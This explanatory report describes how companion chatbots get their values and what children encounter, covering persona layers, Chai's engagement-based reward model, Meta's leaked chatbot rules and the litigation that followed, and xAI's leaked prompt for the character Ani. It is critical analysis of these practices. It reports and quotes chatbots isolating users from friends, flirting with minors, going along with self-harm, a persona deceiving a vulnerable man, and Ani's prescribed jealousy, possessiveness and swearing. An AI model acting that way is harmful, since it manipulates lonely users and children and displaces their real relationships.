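# Whose values companion AI carries: operators, companies and a child's idea of friendship

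## How a companion chatbot gets its character, and who writes each part

A companion chatbot is an AI system that talks in a human-like way and can sustain a social relationship with a user over many conversations. Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and Chai sell chatbots for that purpose, and their characters present themselves as friends, mentors, partners or figures from fiction. A general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can fill the same role when a teenager talks to it every evening about their day. Users can feel that they have a relationship with a chatbot whether or not the software has feelings. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that probably came from teenagers. They trace the feeling of a relationship to replies that respond to what the user has just written, continuity between conversations, and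 the impression of talking to a particular someone.

Several parties shape a companion chatbot's character. The developer trains the underlying language model, the program that produces the text. The operator puts that model into a product and writes its standing instructions. The user talks to the chatbot and, on many services, also writes part of its character. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, while a start-up that rents another firm's model is only an operator. Companies use different terms for these roles. Lambert compares the main documents in *Lecture 13*, part of a course on how companies train models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls a business that builds on its model an "operator", whereas OpenAI calls it a "developer". Both companies also specify whose instructions take priority.

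A chatbot's values can mean conduct that a parent could observe, whatever produces it: what the chatbot praises, what it discourages, what it asks of the child and what it refuses. Used this way, the word need not imply that the chatbot believes anything. *Social AI Companions*, by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, gives an example from the organisation's product tests. When testers wrote that their real friends were worried about how much they used the companion, the chatbots discouraged them from listening to those friends, which put the conversation ahead of the friendships.

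### How many young people use them

The figures that politicians and journalists quote most come from a survey for Common Sense Media in spring 2025. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, reported that 72% of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. All three percentages are shares of the whole sample, but US senator Edward Markey (2025), in a letter to Meta's chief executive, wrongly gave the 52% as a share of users. EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) adds that 719 of the teenagers came from a panel built by random sampling and 341 from one that was not.

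The definition was broad. Respondents read that companions are like digital friends or characters, available at any time for conversations that feel personal. The examples were Character.AI and Replika, but the definition also covered ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them as companions. Anthropic's terms required users to be 18 at the time, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) pointed out. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with general chatbots, which would inflate the 72% somewhat, but he still thought the true number was large. The survey's narrower answers are more informative. A third of the teenagers used companions for some kind of social interaction or relationship, 9% used them as a friend or best friend, and 46% regarded them as a tool or program.

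Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a newer survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, carried out in March 2026. It covered younger children but did not measure companion use as such, so it cannot show whether the 72% has changed. Two-thirds (67%) had used an AI chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Among children who used any kind of AI, 40% had practised conversations or social skills with it and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems. Only 5% of all the children would take their feelings to a chatbot before a person, but the share was 14% among those who often felt lonely. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) did ask about companion apps, and 58% of their 284 participants aged 11 to 15 had used one. They recruited families through an online research panel, and nearly every parent in it already used chatbots, so that share is probably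 higher than the national one.

### The layers of a persona

The persona is the character that a chatbot presents: its name, manner, feelings and stated relationship to the user. Six layers go into it.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can see it | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage training | The authors of the collected text; the developer chooses the collection | Mostly the developer alone | Slowly, with a new model |
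| Tuning | The developer, with paid raters and sometimes users | The developer, apart from any principles it publishes | Weeks or months for new training; days to bring back an old version |
| System prompt | The operator | The operator, unless it publishes the text or someone leaks it | Almost at once |
| Character definition | Often a user, otherwise the operator | Its author and the operator; on some services, other users | Almost at once |
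| Stored memory | The user's words, as the operator's software selects them | The operator, and the user where the app allows it | With each conversation |
| Product features | The operator's designers | Users see the feature, seldom the aim behind it | With an update to the app or its settings |

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. To predict dialogue well, it has to imitate the speakers. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* says the model therefore learns a large cast of human-like characters, based on real people, characters in novels and science-fiction robots. On Anthropic's account, later training picks out one of them, the helpful "Assistant", and refines it without changing its basic nature. The company says it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. If this account is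 right, an operator who wants a chatbot to say "I missed you" has little to build, because the model has already learned from novels how a friend would say it. Anthropic offers this as a theory, and is unsure how complete it is or whether it will hold as later training grows.

In tuning, the later stage of training, the developer uses examples, ratings and written rules to make some replies more likely and others less. Many developers also keep a behaviour document, which describes how their models should behave. Traits from tuning are harder to override than traits from instructions. In an experiment Lambert describes, researchers told models to drop their assigned personas. The models easily dropped personas that came from a system prompt but kept those that came from tuning. New training takes time, but a company that has kept an older version of a model can restore it quickly. When OpenAI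 retired a popular model in August 2025 and users protested, it brought the model back for paying customers within about 24 hours.

Teenagers can help tune a chatbot without knowing it. Markey quotes a 2023 letter in which Meta told him it had to "take feedback and build models on data from teens, as well as adults". A 14-year-old who likes one answer and abandons another may influence how a later model talks to other 14-year-olds.

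The operator writes the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. Most users never see it. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own Claude apps, but *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) records the company's warning that these prompts do not apply to products that others build on its models. A parent therefore cannot tell from Anthropic's page what instructions a companion app built on Claude uses.

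### One message, three system prompts

An invented example shows how much the system prompt can affect a chatbot's reply. A 12-year-old writes that her best friend has ignored her all week and that she does not know what she did wrong. The model, the tuning and her message stay the same, and only the system prompt changes.

Suppose the operator has written: "Help the child look after her friendships. Suggest something she can do, and mention an adult who could help." The chatbot might reply: "That sounds like a lonely week. People go quiet for all sorts of reasons, and you may not have done anything. Could you ask her at lunch tomorrow if something's wrong? You could try out the words on someone at home first." Here the chatbot would be suggesting that the girl do something mildly frightening, away from the screen, on the assumption that the friendship is worth the trouble.

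Now suppose the prompt reads, "You are the user's closest friend. Make her feel that nobody understands her as you do." The reply becomes, "I would never ignore you. She doesn't see how special you are, but I do. Tell me everything, I'm always here." The chatbot offers itself as the substitute. It also suggests to the girl that a real friend is always available and never goes quiet, a standard no classmate can meet. This reply is invented, but it is close to one that Kim, a psychologist, describes in Axios' *AI companions*, where a chatbot claims to understand a child better than the child's brother does.

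A third operator's only instructions are "Keep the conversation going. End each reply with a question." The chatbot answers, "Ugh, that's horrible. What was the last thing she said to you? Who does she sit with now?" This reply gives no advice, good or bad. The girl goes over the injury again in more detail, and the session gets longer. She sees only one of the three replies, and a reviewer looking for rude or dangerous content would pass all of them.

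Experiments with real models support the general point, with a limit. Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, sent six models 80 artificial messages in which a user described an unhealthy way of coping with, for example, stress or loneliness and sought support for it. The researchers tested every message with no system prompt, with a prompt for a supportive and friendly companion, and with a prompt that told the model to "strongly validate the user's feelings". Another model scored the 1,440 replies from 0 to 2, and the researchers checked a tenth of the scores by hand.

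The friendly prompt did little harm and made replies more empathetic. Under the validating prompt, replies were still empathetic but much less helpful. The average score for pointing the user towards other people or professionals fell from 1.26 with no prompt to 0.75, and the score for constructive support fell from 1.46 to 1.06. When one user wanted encouragement to extend a streak of days without speaking to anyone, several replies praised this as independence or strength. Four of the six models became markedly less safe under the validating prompt. Claude and MiniMax, a Chinese model, held roughly steady, so tuning can limit the effect of an operator's instructions. Each test was a single message, and none was specifically about a child. Developers have since replaced the versions tested, so the ranking of models is out of date.

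A blunter test found a similar split. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* reports that a benchmark called HumaneBench tested 15 models in 800 situations. About two-thirds of the models turned to harmful behaviour when instructed to disregard the user's wellbeing.

An operator could write a warm companion that still encourages a child to turn to other people. Kim and colleagues showed their participants two written conversations about a student whose group had ignored the student's ideas. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it was kind but pointed out that AI does not have feelings. Both encouraged the student to speak to the group again. Of the young people who stated a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% chose the first style and 13.8% the second; among parents, 28.8% chose the second. The young participants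 felt closer to the first chatbot, but the difference in how helpful they found the two was too small to be statistically reliable. Their preference creates a commercial temptation, since a company that picks its prompts by what young users like will drift towards "I'm always here", whether or not the chatbot still encourages them to talk to other people. The participants only read the conversations, so the study does not show which style they would prefer after using a chatbot for a month.

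### What users write, and what the app adds

A character definition, which tells the model what persona to play, often comes below the operator's prompt. In Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for people who submit models to the Chai app, this definition consists of only a name, a description of the personality and a sample conversation. Users had written about five million of these characters, and any one model might have to play all of them.

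The guide also explains how the software cuts text to fit what the model can take in at once, which in Chai's setup is 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) by default. The software always keeps the personality description, but limits it to half that space and cuts any excess from the end. It drops the opening lines of the sample conversation as the real chat grows. An author who ended a long description with "encourage users to see their friends" could therefore lose that line. Current models can take in far more text, but the operator still decides what to drop when text exceeds the limit.

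Users of general assistants can also shape the AI's character. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, questioned 169 adults who had customised an AI through ChatGPT's custom instructions, Google's Gems, Character.AI or similar tools. Many felt that the result was their own and that they controlled it. The researchers suspect that some of this control is an illusion, which they call "pseudo-autonomy", because the platform limits what users can change and how the system responds. A child who types "be my loyal best friend" chooses the role, but the developer's tuning and the operator's prompt do much to determine how the chatbot shows loyalty when the child mentions a quarrel at school.

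Stored memory gives a series of chats a shared past. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) distinguish the underlying model from the long-running agent, which remembers and adapts and is what people form bonds with. The user supplies the content of the memory, but somebody has to decide what the system keeps and when it brings it up. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) treats whether, when and how to use a memory as separate design choices, after participants described both welcome continuity and unwanted reminders of old matters. In the invented case, a chatbot that mentions the silent week three months later might show that it has kept track, or might reopen a quarrel the two girls have long forgotten.

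The outermost layer is the app, with its notifications, gifts, streaks, points for closeness and paid extras. Deconstructor of Fun's *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed*, a games-industry analysis, describes Bside, a 2026 game in which players create a character, then dress it, give it presents and check on it daily. Everything the character does becomes a memory, so the player has more to come back to. The game includes chat, but chat is deliberately not the main entry point. A design like this encourages daily use even before the model has written anything. Features can also encourage users to stop for a while. OpenAI told Axios that ChatGPT nudges users to take breaks during long sessions.

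### Values that someone wrote and values that a target produced

Some of a companion's values are written down, either by an employee in a system prompt or behaviour document, or by a user in a character definition. Anyone who obtains the text can quote it and argue with its author. Other values result from the score that training or selection raises, and no document states them.

Chai supplies an unusually clear case. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, set out to make the app's chatbots hold users for longer. They began with a small language model tuned on novels, since ordinary conversation data had made it dull. Then they took records of real chats and labelled each reply by what the user did next. In the simplest version a reply counted as good if the user wrote anything back, and as bad if the conversation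 stopped there. A second model, the reward model, learned to estimate

R(reply) = P(the user writes again | the reply and the conversation so far).

From then on, the chatbot drafted several candidate replies at each turn, four in one set of tests, and the app showed the user the one with the highest R. The language model did not change. The researchers also tried labels based on users' star ratings and on their requests for a different answer. In live tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, and over 30% more users came back.

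The company chose its target openly, but the system could favour replies that discourage the user from leaving without anyone having to write that instruction. Given the three answers to the 12-year-old, such a filter would probably choose the string of questions. The answer that sends her off to plan tomorrow's lunch may well end the chat, and would then count as a failure. This is an inference from the formula. The headline results cover conversation length and return visits, and a chat can also run long because it is funny. The language model was also tiny by current standards. The commercial aim has lasted, however, and CHAI's *Applied Research* still names monetisation and engagement as the measures that better AI improves.

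Tuning can also produce conduct that nobody wanted. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained small models to speak as a person would, with no particular belief attached, and then gave them 40 messages from imaginary users in distress. The share of replies that suggested seeking help was 33 percentage points lower in one model than in its untrained version, and 23 points lower in another. A third model's share fell by 10 points, which could be chance. Larger commercial models may behave differently, but every companion app offers a character that speaks as a person, and an operator could cause this side effect while trying only to make that character sound natural.

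When a companion's values come from a target rather than written instructions, outsiders have to infer them from its behaviour. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) attempts this with inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers collect transcripts of companions talking with vulnerable users and calculate which set of rewards would best explain the replies. They rely on transcripts because platforms rarely disclose their reward signals or safety policies. According to the paper, even the policies and signals that platforms do disclose often fail to predict how the chatbot behaves in use.

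## Meta's internal rules for its chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document. "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages and told Meta's staff and contractors which chatbot replies to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's AI products. The rules applied to Meta AI, the general assistant in Meta's apps Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and to the other chatbots available there. Meta is both developer and operator, because it trains the models and runs the apps, so its staff decided most of what a teenager's chatbot would praise, discourage or refuse.

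Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. According to the document, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters story carried by Global News, quotes the document's caveat that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The rules set a minimum, which can have a surprisingly large effect in training.

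### How sample answers become behaviour

A rule book of this kind gives sample prompts with possible replies and labels each reply acceptable or unacceptable. Reuters did not describe exactly how Meta applied its labels, but companies usually have contractors read a prompt and several replies drafted by the model. The contractors reject any reply that the rules forbid and rate the rest for qualities such as helpfulness and warmth. Engineers then tune the model on the best replies, or use the ratings to train a reward model and tune the chatbot to score well on it. From many such judgements, the model learns a general pattern that it applies to new prompts. Staff can also use the samples to test a finished model, or to build filters that stop a bad reply before the user sees it.

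In an invented example, a 13-year-old asks, "Do you love me?" and the model drafts two replies. One is "Of course I do. I think about you all day." The other is "I'm an AI, so I can't love anyone, but I'm glad you like talking to me. Who do you feel close to at school?" Raters give the first reply 4.5 out of 5 for warmth and the second 3.5. If the rules forbid declarations of love to minors, contractors throw out the first reply and the model learns from the second. If the rules allow them, the model learns from the first because it scored higher. The model can therefore learn to tell children it loves them without anyone instructing it to.

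The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of the sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. These reports are evidence of what the chatbots did, which the rules alone do not prove because contractors make mistakes and models generalise badly.

### What the rules allowed and what Meta removed

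The passage that caused the most anger allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Chatbots could also praise a child's looks in that tone, and one sample reply was addressed to an eight-year-old. But the rules barred replies that described a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes another line barring chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay.

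These limits show that the permission was probably not an oversight. Whoever wrote the passage had considered where a chatbot should stop with a child, and had drawn the line between romance and explicit sex. The example of an eight-year-old is also puzzling, because Meta offered its chatbots only to users aged 13 and over (Bellan, 2025, *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*). The writers may have expected younger children to use the chatbots anyway, or simply wanted an extreme example.

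After Reuters sent its questions, Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages had been "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of approvals. The departments may have read the passages and accepted them, or they may have approved 200 pages without reading the examples closely; the public evidence does not show which. Either way, the review failed to stop a rule that the company disowned as soon as a reporter asked about it.

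Stone told Reuters that Meta had not revised the other passages the agency had flagged. The rules prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people based on protected characteristics, which allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also invent a damaging story about a living person if it labelled the story untrue.

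Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would permit some of this. Douek pointed out that a company that lets a user post something offensive is in a different position from one whose own product writes it.

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day and demanded internal documents, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces investigation over AI bots talking to kids inappropriately*. In September, Markey called on Meta to end minors' access to its chatbots. He had warned Zuckerberg about the risks to young people in a letter two years earlier.

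### Why Meta wanted chatbots that act as friends

Nobody at Meta has publicly explained why the passages about children were written. The company's reasons for wanting companionable characters are better documented. In spring 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American had fewer than three friends and wanted something like 15. He thought AI could meet part of that demand but doubted it would replace in-person friendships. He was expressing concern about loneliness and also describing a very large market.

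*Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* adds a claim from Reuters' reporting that Zuckerberg told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible. That instruction would give product teams a reason to resist any rule that made a character less engaging. The claim does not show that Zuckerberg knew of the passages on children.

New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes an internal Meta presentation from May 2020 that describes approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens" that keep them coming back to Instagram. Another slide links fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. The slides are about likes, comments and messages between people, and Meta had no companion characters at the time. But a chatbot can give approval in every reply, at any hour, without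 another person having to respond. That would have been obviously useful to staff who already measured approval by its effect on return visits.

Meta also designed chatbot characters itself, including Big sis Billie, which was supposed to be an older sister. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed the Reuters reporter who broke the story of the rule book. On the day he broke that story, Horwitz also published an article about a man with a cognitive impairment who believed Billie was real. PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids* recounts that Billie flirted with the man, gave him a false address and encouraged him to visit, and that he died after a fall on the way.

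The man was an adult, so the case is not evidence about children. A parent who saw the name would have expected a sister, but the case shows that the relationship a company advertises may be a poor guide to how the character behaves.

In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford said that such characters all let users shape a perfect persona that has no needs of its own. Mahari worried that lawmakers would focus on age limits and leave lonely adults with little protection. The point about needs applies especially to a child, who is still learning that friends get tired, want a turn and sometimes say no.

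In August 2025 Meta also made Robby Starbuck an adviser on political bias. Starbuck is a conservative activist who had sued the company over false statements by its chatbot. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) treats the appointment and the leaked rules as part of the same turn against "woke AI". The connection is weak for the passages on children. Reuters already had the rule book that month, so Starbuck's appointment can hardly have produced it, and political bias is a separate matter from romance with minors. The appointment may be better evidence of Meta's willingness to keep the passages on race.

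### A product test and a second leak

Two weeks after the Reuters story, Common Sense Media published a test of Meta AI. Adult testers used accounts registered to teenagers and talked to the assistant about mental health and other risky subjects. In some conversations the assistant went along with plans for self-harm or disordered eating instead of directing the user to support, and it sometimes returned to the subject in later chats. It also presented itself as a real friend. Parents could not switch it off. The organisation advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI.

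Because the testers set out to find failures, their results don't show how often real teenagers encounter them. Still, they were testing the standard assistant inside Instagram, which a 13-year-old could open without looking for a companion. The test also covered risks that the argument over romance had left out. A chatbot that never flirts can still fail a child in danger, and the memory that makes it seem like a friend can reintroduce the danger later.

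At the end of August, Meta announced what its spokesperson Stephanie Otway called "interim changes". The company would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance with teenagers, and to refer teenagers to expert help on the most serious subjects. It also limited teenagers to a smaller set of characters, intended for education and creativity. According to The Decoder, Otway conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate.

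A few weeks later Business Insider obtained the guidelines that contractors were now using, which Engadget summarises in *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*. The guidelines barred romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one, and barred advice to minors about romantic physical contact. Chatbots could still discuss child abuse, provided they did not enable or encourage it. That exception is sensible because an abused child may tell a chatbot before anyone else, and a model trained to avoid the whole subject would refuse to discuss it.

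The new rules required a chatbot to stop before romance, whereas the old ones had required it to stop only before explicit sex. How much protection this gives depends on whether the system has the user's correct age, because a 12-year-old who has entered an adult's date of birth may get a chatbot that follows the rules for adults.

The public learned of both versions through journalists. Staff from three departments and the chief ethicist had approved the first, and families had no chance to object until a news agency obtained a copy. Meta later said it had corrected the rules but declined to give Reuters the new text. Bellan reported that Sarah Gardner of Heat Initiative, a child safety group, asked the company to release the new text so that parents could see what the chatbots were allowed to do. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found the contents grim but called documents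 like this some of the best available guides to how such systems can be expected to behave.

### What teenagers can use now, and what parents can see

In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, or block individual characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. The suspension was to cover users who had given a teenager's date of birth and those Meta's software flagged as suspected minors. Its effect was limited because teenagers could still use the general assistant, which Common Sense Media's tests had found also acted as a friend.

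Later changes gave parents more information. In July 2026 Meta said it would alert parents when a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October it added supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their children have raised but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). The tools are available worldwide and also let parents restrict what teenagers do in the app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

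Showing parents only the topics leaves a teenager some privacy, which matters to a 16-year-old with a question they cannot ask at home. It also hides the chatbot's replies, which Meta is responsible for. If the 12-year-old whose best friend had gone quiet were a little older and used Meta AI, her mother might see that she had asked about friendship, but not whether the chatbot had suggested a talk at lunch or offered itself as a replacement. The new tools leave Meta in control of the rules for the chatbot's behaviour.

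### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. In January 2026, shortly before the trial, Reuters reported on internal messages that the state had obtained and filed with the court. The state argued that the messages showed Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI characters even though safety staff had warned that the characters could have sexual conversations. Stone replied that the state had picked documents selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg saying explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. The filing comes closer than anything else in the public record to identifying who made the decision, but it presents the state's interpretation of Meta's messages.

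In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, $375 million in all. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had known. The verdict therefore concerns what Meta told young users about its platforms and does not establish who chose the chatbots' values.

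Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court then heard the second part of the case without a jury. On 6 August, he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. One of his findings, two sentences long, deals with chatbots. He found that the harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extends to sexualised use of the chatbots, relying on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse them. The finding concerns what users can get the chatbots to do, and in it the judge did not name anyone at Meta as having decided to allow it.

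The order that followed is more specific. Under it, Meta's chatbots may not have romantic or sexualised conversations with children in the state, and the company must also stop adults there from using the chatbots to act out or talk about sexualised contact with a child. KSL NewsRadio's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (2026) quotes the clause and reports that the decree lasts five years.

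Biedscheid refused the state's request for changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll and autoplay. The judge thought the changes might infringe the company's free speech rights, harm its competitive position and conflict with Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. Douek's distinction may help explain why a restriction on chatbots was easier to impose, since their replies come from Meta's own product. The state had framed its whole case similarly. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, it deliberately sued over how Meta designed its products rather than treating the company as a publisher.

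The order may take a long time to affect any child. It applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta would have to work out which users are in the state, probably from their internet addresses, and which are children, but federal privacy law restricts the data it can collect from those under 13.

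The clause is also narrow, because a chatbot could comply with it and still tell a lonely 14-year-old that nobody else understands her.

### The national settlement

Less than three weeks after that ruling, Meta settled a separate case with a coalition of 51 attorneys general. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for users under 18. The changes include a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., muted notifications during school hours and stronger age checks, with an independent auditor for five years. Meta signed on 25 August, and the court has since entered the judgment, so all the deadlines in the agreement are now running, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

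The settlement does not contain New Mexico's ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, told Fortune (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*) that he had hoped for a national agreement with "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors", though he called the deal real progress. The main points in Meta's announcement (Meta, 2026) are time limits, night-time blocks, muted notifications and parental controls, and they do not mention chatbots.

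The likely reason is the history of the case. The states filed their complaint in October 2023, weeks after Meta introduced its first AI characters, and the California Attorney General describes it as a case about features of Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use. The daily limit may still shorten the time a teenager spends with a chatbot inside those two apps, but it does not change what the chatbot says, and Meta also offers its assistant in a separate app. Gioino reports that Torrez had already begun drafting a state law to extend child safety protections to AI chatbots.

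## xAI's instructions for the companions Ani and Rudi

Meta's rule book set limits for all of its chatbots, while each set of leaked instructions for Grok's companions describes one character and how it should treat the user. Elon Musk's company xAI trains the Grok models and runs the Grok app, so it is both developer and operator. It has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

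Musk, xAI's owner, announced the companions on 14 July 2025. Ani is an animated 22-year-old woman in gothic clothes who flirts with the user, and Rudi is a red panda who tells stories. A male companion, Valentine, followed. Euronews (2025) reported that xAI was also hiring an engineer for "waifus", a Japanese term for fictional characters who become romantic partners. Musk personally oversaw Ani's creation, according to Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

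### How the prompts became public

On launch day, the X account @techdevnotes posted what it claimed were Ani's instructions, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. The trade press soon quoted phrases from the same text, and MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* attributed them to xAI.

Better evidence came on 18 August, when 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for its personas, including Ani. According to MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More*, 404 Media found them in the site's back-end code, along with prompts for a therapist, a loyal friend and a homework helper. OECD's incident record *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) shows that TechCrunch covered the exposure the same day. 404 Media quotes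 the prompt for a "crazy conspiracist", which includes an instruction to keep the human engaged by asking follow-up questions. That instruction is close to the third invented prompt for the 12-year-old, which only prolonged the chat.

The exposure establishes that xAI had a prompt for Ani, but not that every line of the full text now circulating, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, is authentic. That text is an undated repost. Its most striking phrases match those quoted in July, but Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a page from the site that shares its name with the X account, describes her possessiveness more mildly and presents the codependent relationship as something she secretly desires. Either xAI revised the prompt or the site paraphrased it. The repost is probably genuine in substance, but its exact wording may belong to only one version.

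### The relationship that Ani's prompt prescribes

Much of Ani's prompt is harmless. She grew up in a small town with a dog called Dominus, likes indie music and prefers quiet nights to crowded parties. The passage on how she should treat the user is different, and its heading includes an instruction not to mention it unless asked. The prompt also contains sexual instructions.

xAI's prompt makes Ani the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a committed, codependent relationship. Codependence usually means an unhealthy bond in which one person's sense of worth depends on being needed by the other. Counsellors try to help people out of such relationships, but this prompt starts the user in one. A user gets total commitment from a character that knows nothing about them, and could conclude that people can love someone they don't know and that needing a person badly is the same as caring for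 them. Another line tells the model to talk as if the two had just met. The model has to reconcile these instructions, which is one reason a prompt is an imperfect guide to what a chatbot will do.

xAI's instructions also have Ani expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", which leaves little room for disagreement and none for anyone else. Most friendships do fine when both people have other friends. A teenager who took Ani's expectation as normal might feel disloyal for spending Saturday with other people, or hurt when a friend did.

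The next instruction is for Ani to be extremely jealous and to shout expletives when she feels jealous. A user who mentions spending an afternoon with someone else gets sworn at, so the easiest way to avoid this is to hide other relationships. An adult user called Carlos told Conger about a similar experience for the New York Times report *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*. When he told Ani that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations, the chatbot swore at him and expressed jealousy. Reminding it that it was an AI made matters worse. This is one man's account, but it closely matches the circulating text and is some evidence that the text is real.

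In the prompt, Ani is also possessive of the user. Possessiveness goes further than jealousy because it is a permanent claim on the other person's time and choices and doesn't need a rival to set it off. In a friendship between children, one child would decide whom the other may sit with.

When a user is rude, xAI instructs Ani in one line of the prompt to turn cold and distant, and in a later line to shout expletives. Turning cold is a reasonable response for a young person to see, since people do withdraw when someone insults them. Her coldness also sets Ani apart from the companions that worried Robert Mahari, which have no needs of their own. Ani has needs, but nearly all are for more of the user's attention. The prompt never has her get tired or busy, or want the user to see a friend.

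Two less conspicuous lines matter as much for friendship. In one, xAI tells the model not to ask whether users are comfortable with a topic, because asking feels unnatural. Friends often find out that they have gone too far by asking, though constant checking would spoil a spoken conversation. In the other, xAI tells Ani to act on her feelings instead of stating them. When she is jealous, the user therefore gets an outburst instead of "I felt left out", which two people could at least discuss.

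xAI's instructions allow Ani to talk about her own life only when it relates directly to what the user has just said. So the user never has to listen to her news for its own sake, though such listening is a large part of what friends do for each other.

The instructions can fairly be defended. Jealous lovers are stock characters in fiction, xAI meant Ani for adults, and adults can enjoy a melodrama without wanting to live in one. Another user, Vivian, told Conger that daily conversations with Valentine had made her happier and more creative. Musk has predicted that the companions will raise the birth rate. The prompt shows what xAI asked for, but no study has measured what users learned from Ani. This defence also assumes that users have other relationships to compare with this one, and a 13-year-old may have none.

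### The affection score

Ani's app also scores the relationship. According to online guides that Conger consulted, users earn points for long conversations, for sharing their hopes and dreams, and for remembering earlier topics. Points raise the relationship level, and higher levels unlock features. Tech Dev Notes lists six outfits for Ani, one of which unlocks at level 5. Software vendor CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani* says the score runs from −10 to +15, so users can also lose points. These figures come from outside xAI, which may have changed them since.

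The prompt makes Ani devoted from the first minute, but the score still makes the user work for her affection. Together they give the user an attachment that already feels complete and a reason to keep building it.

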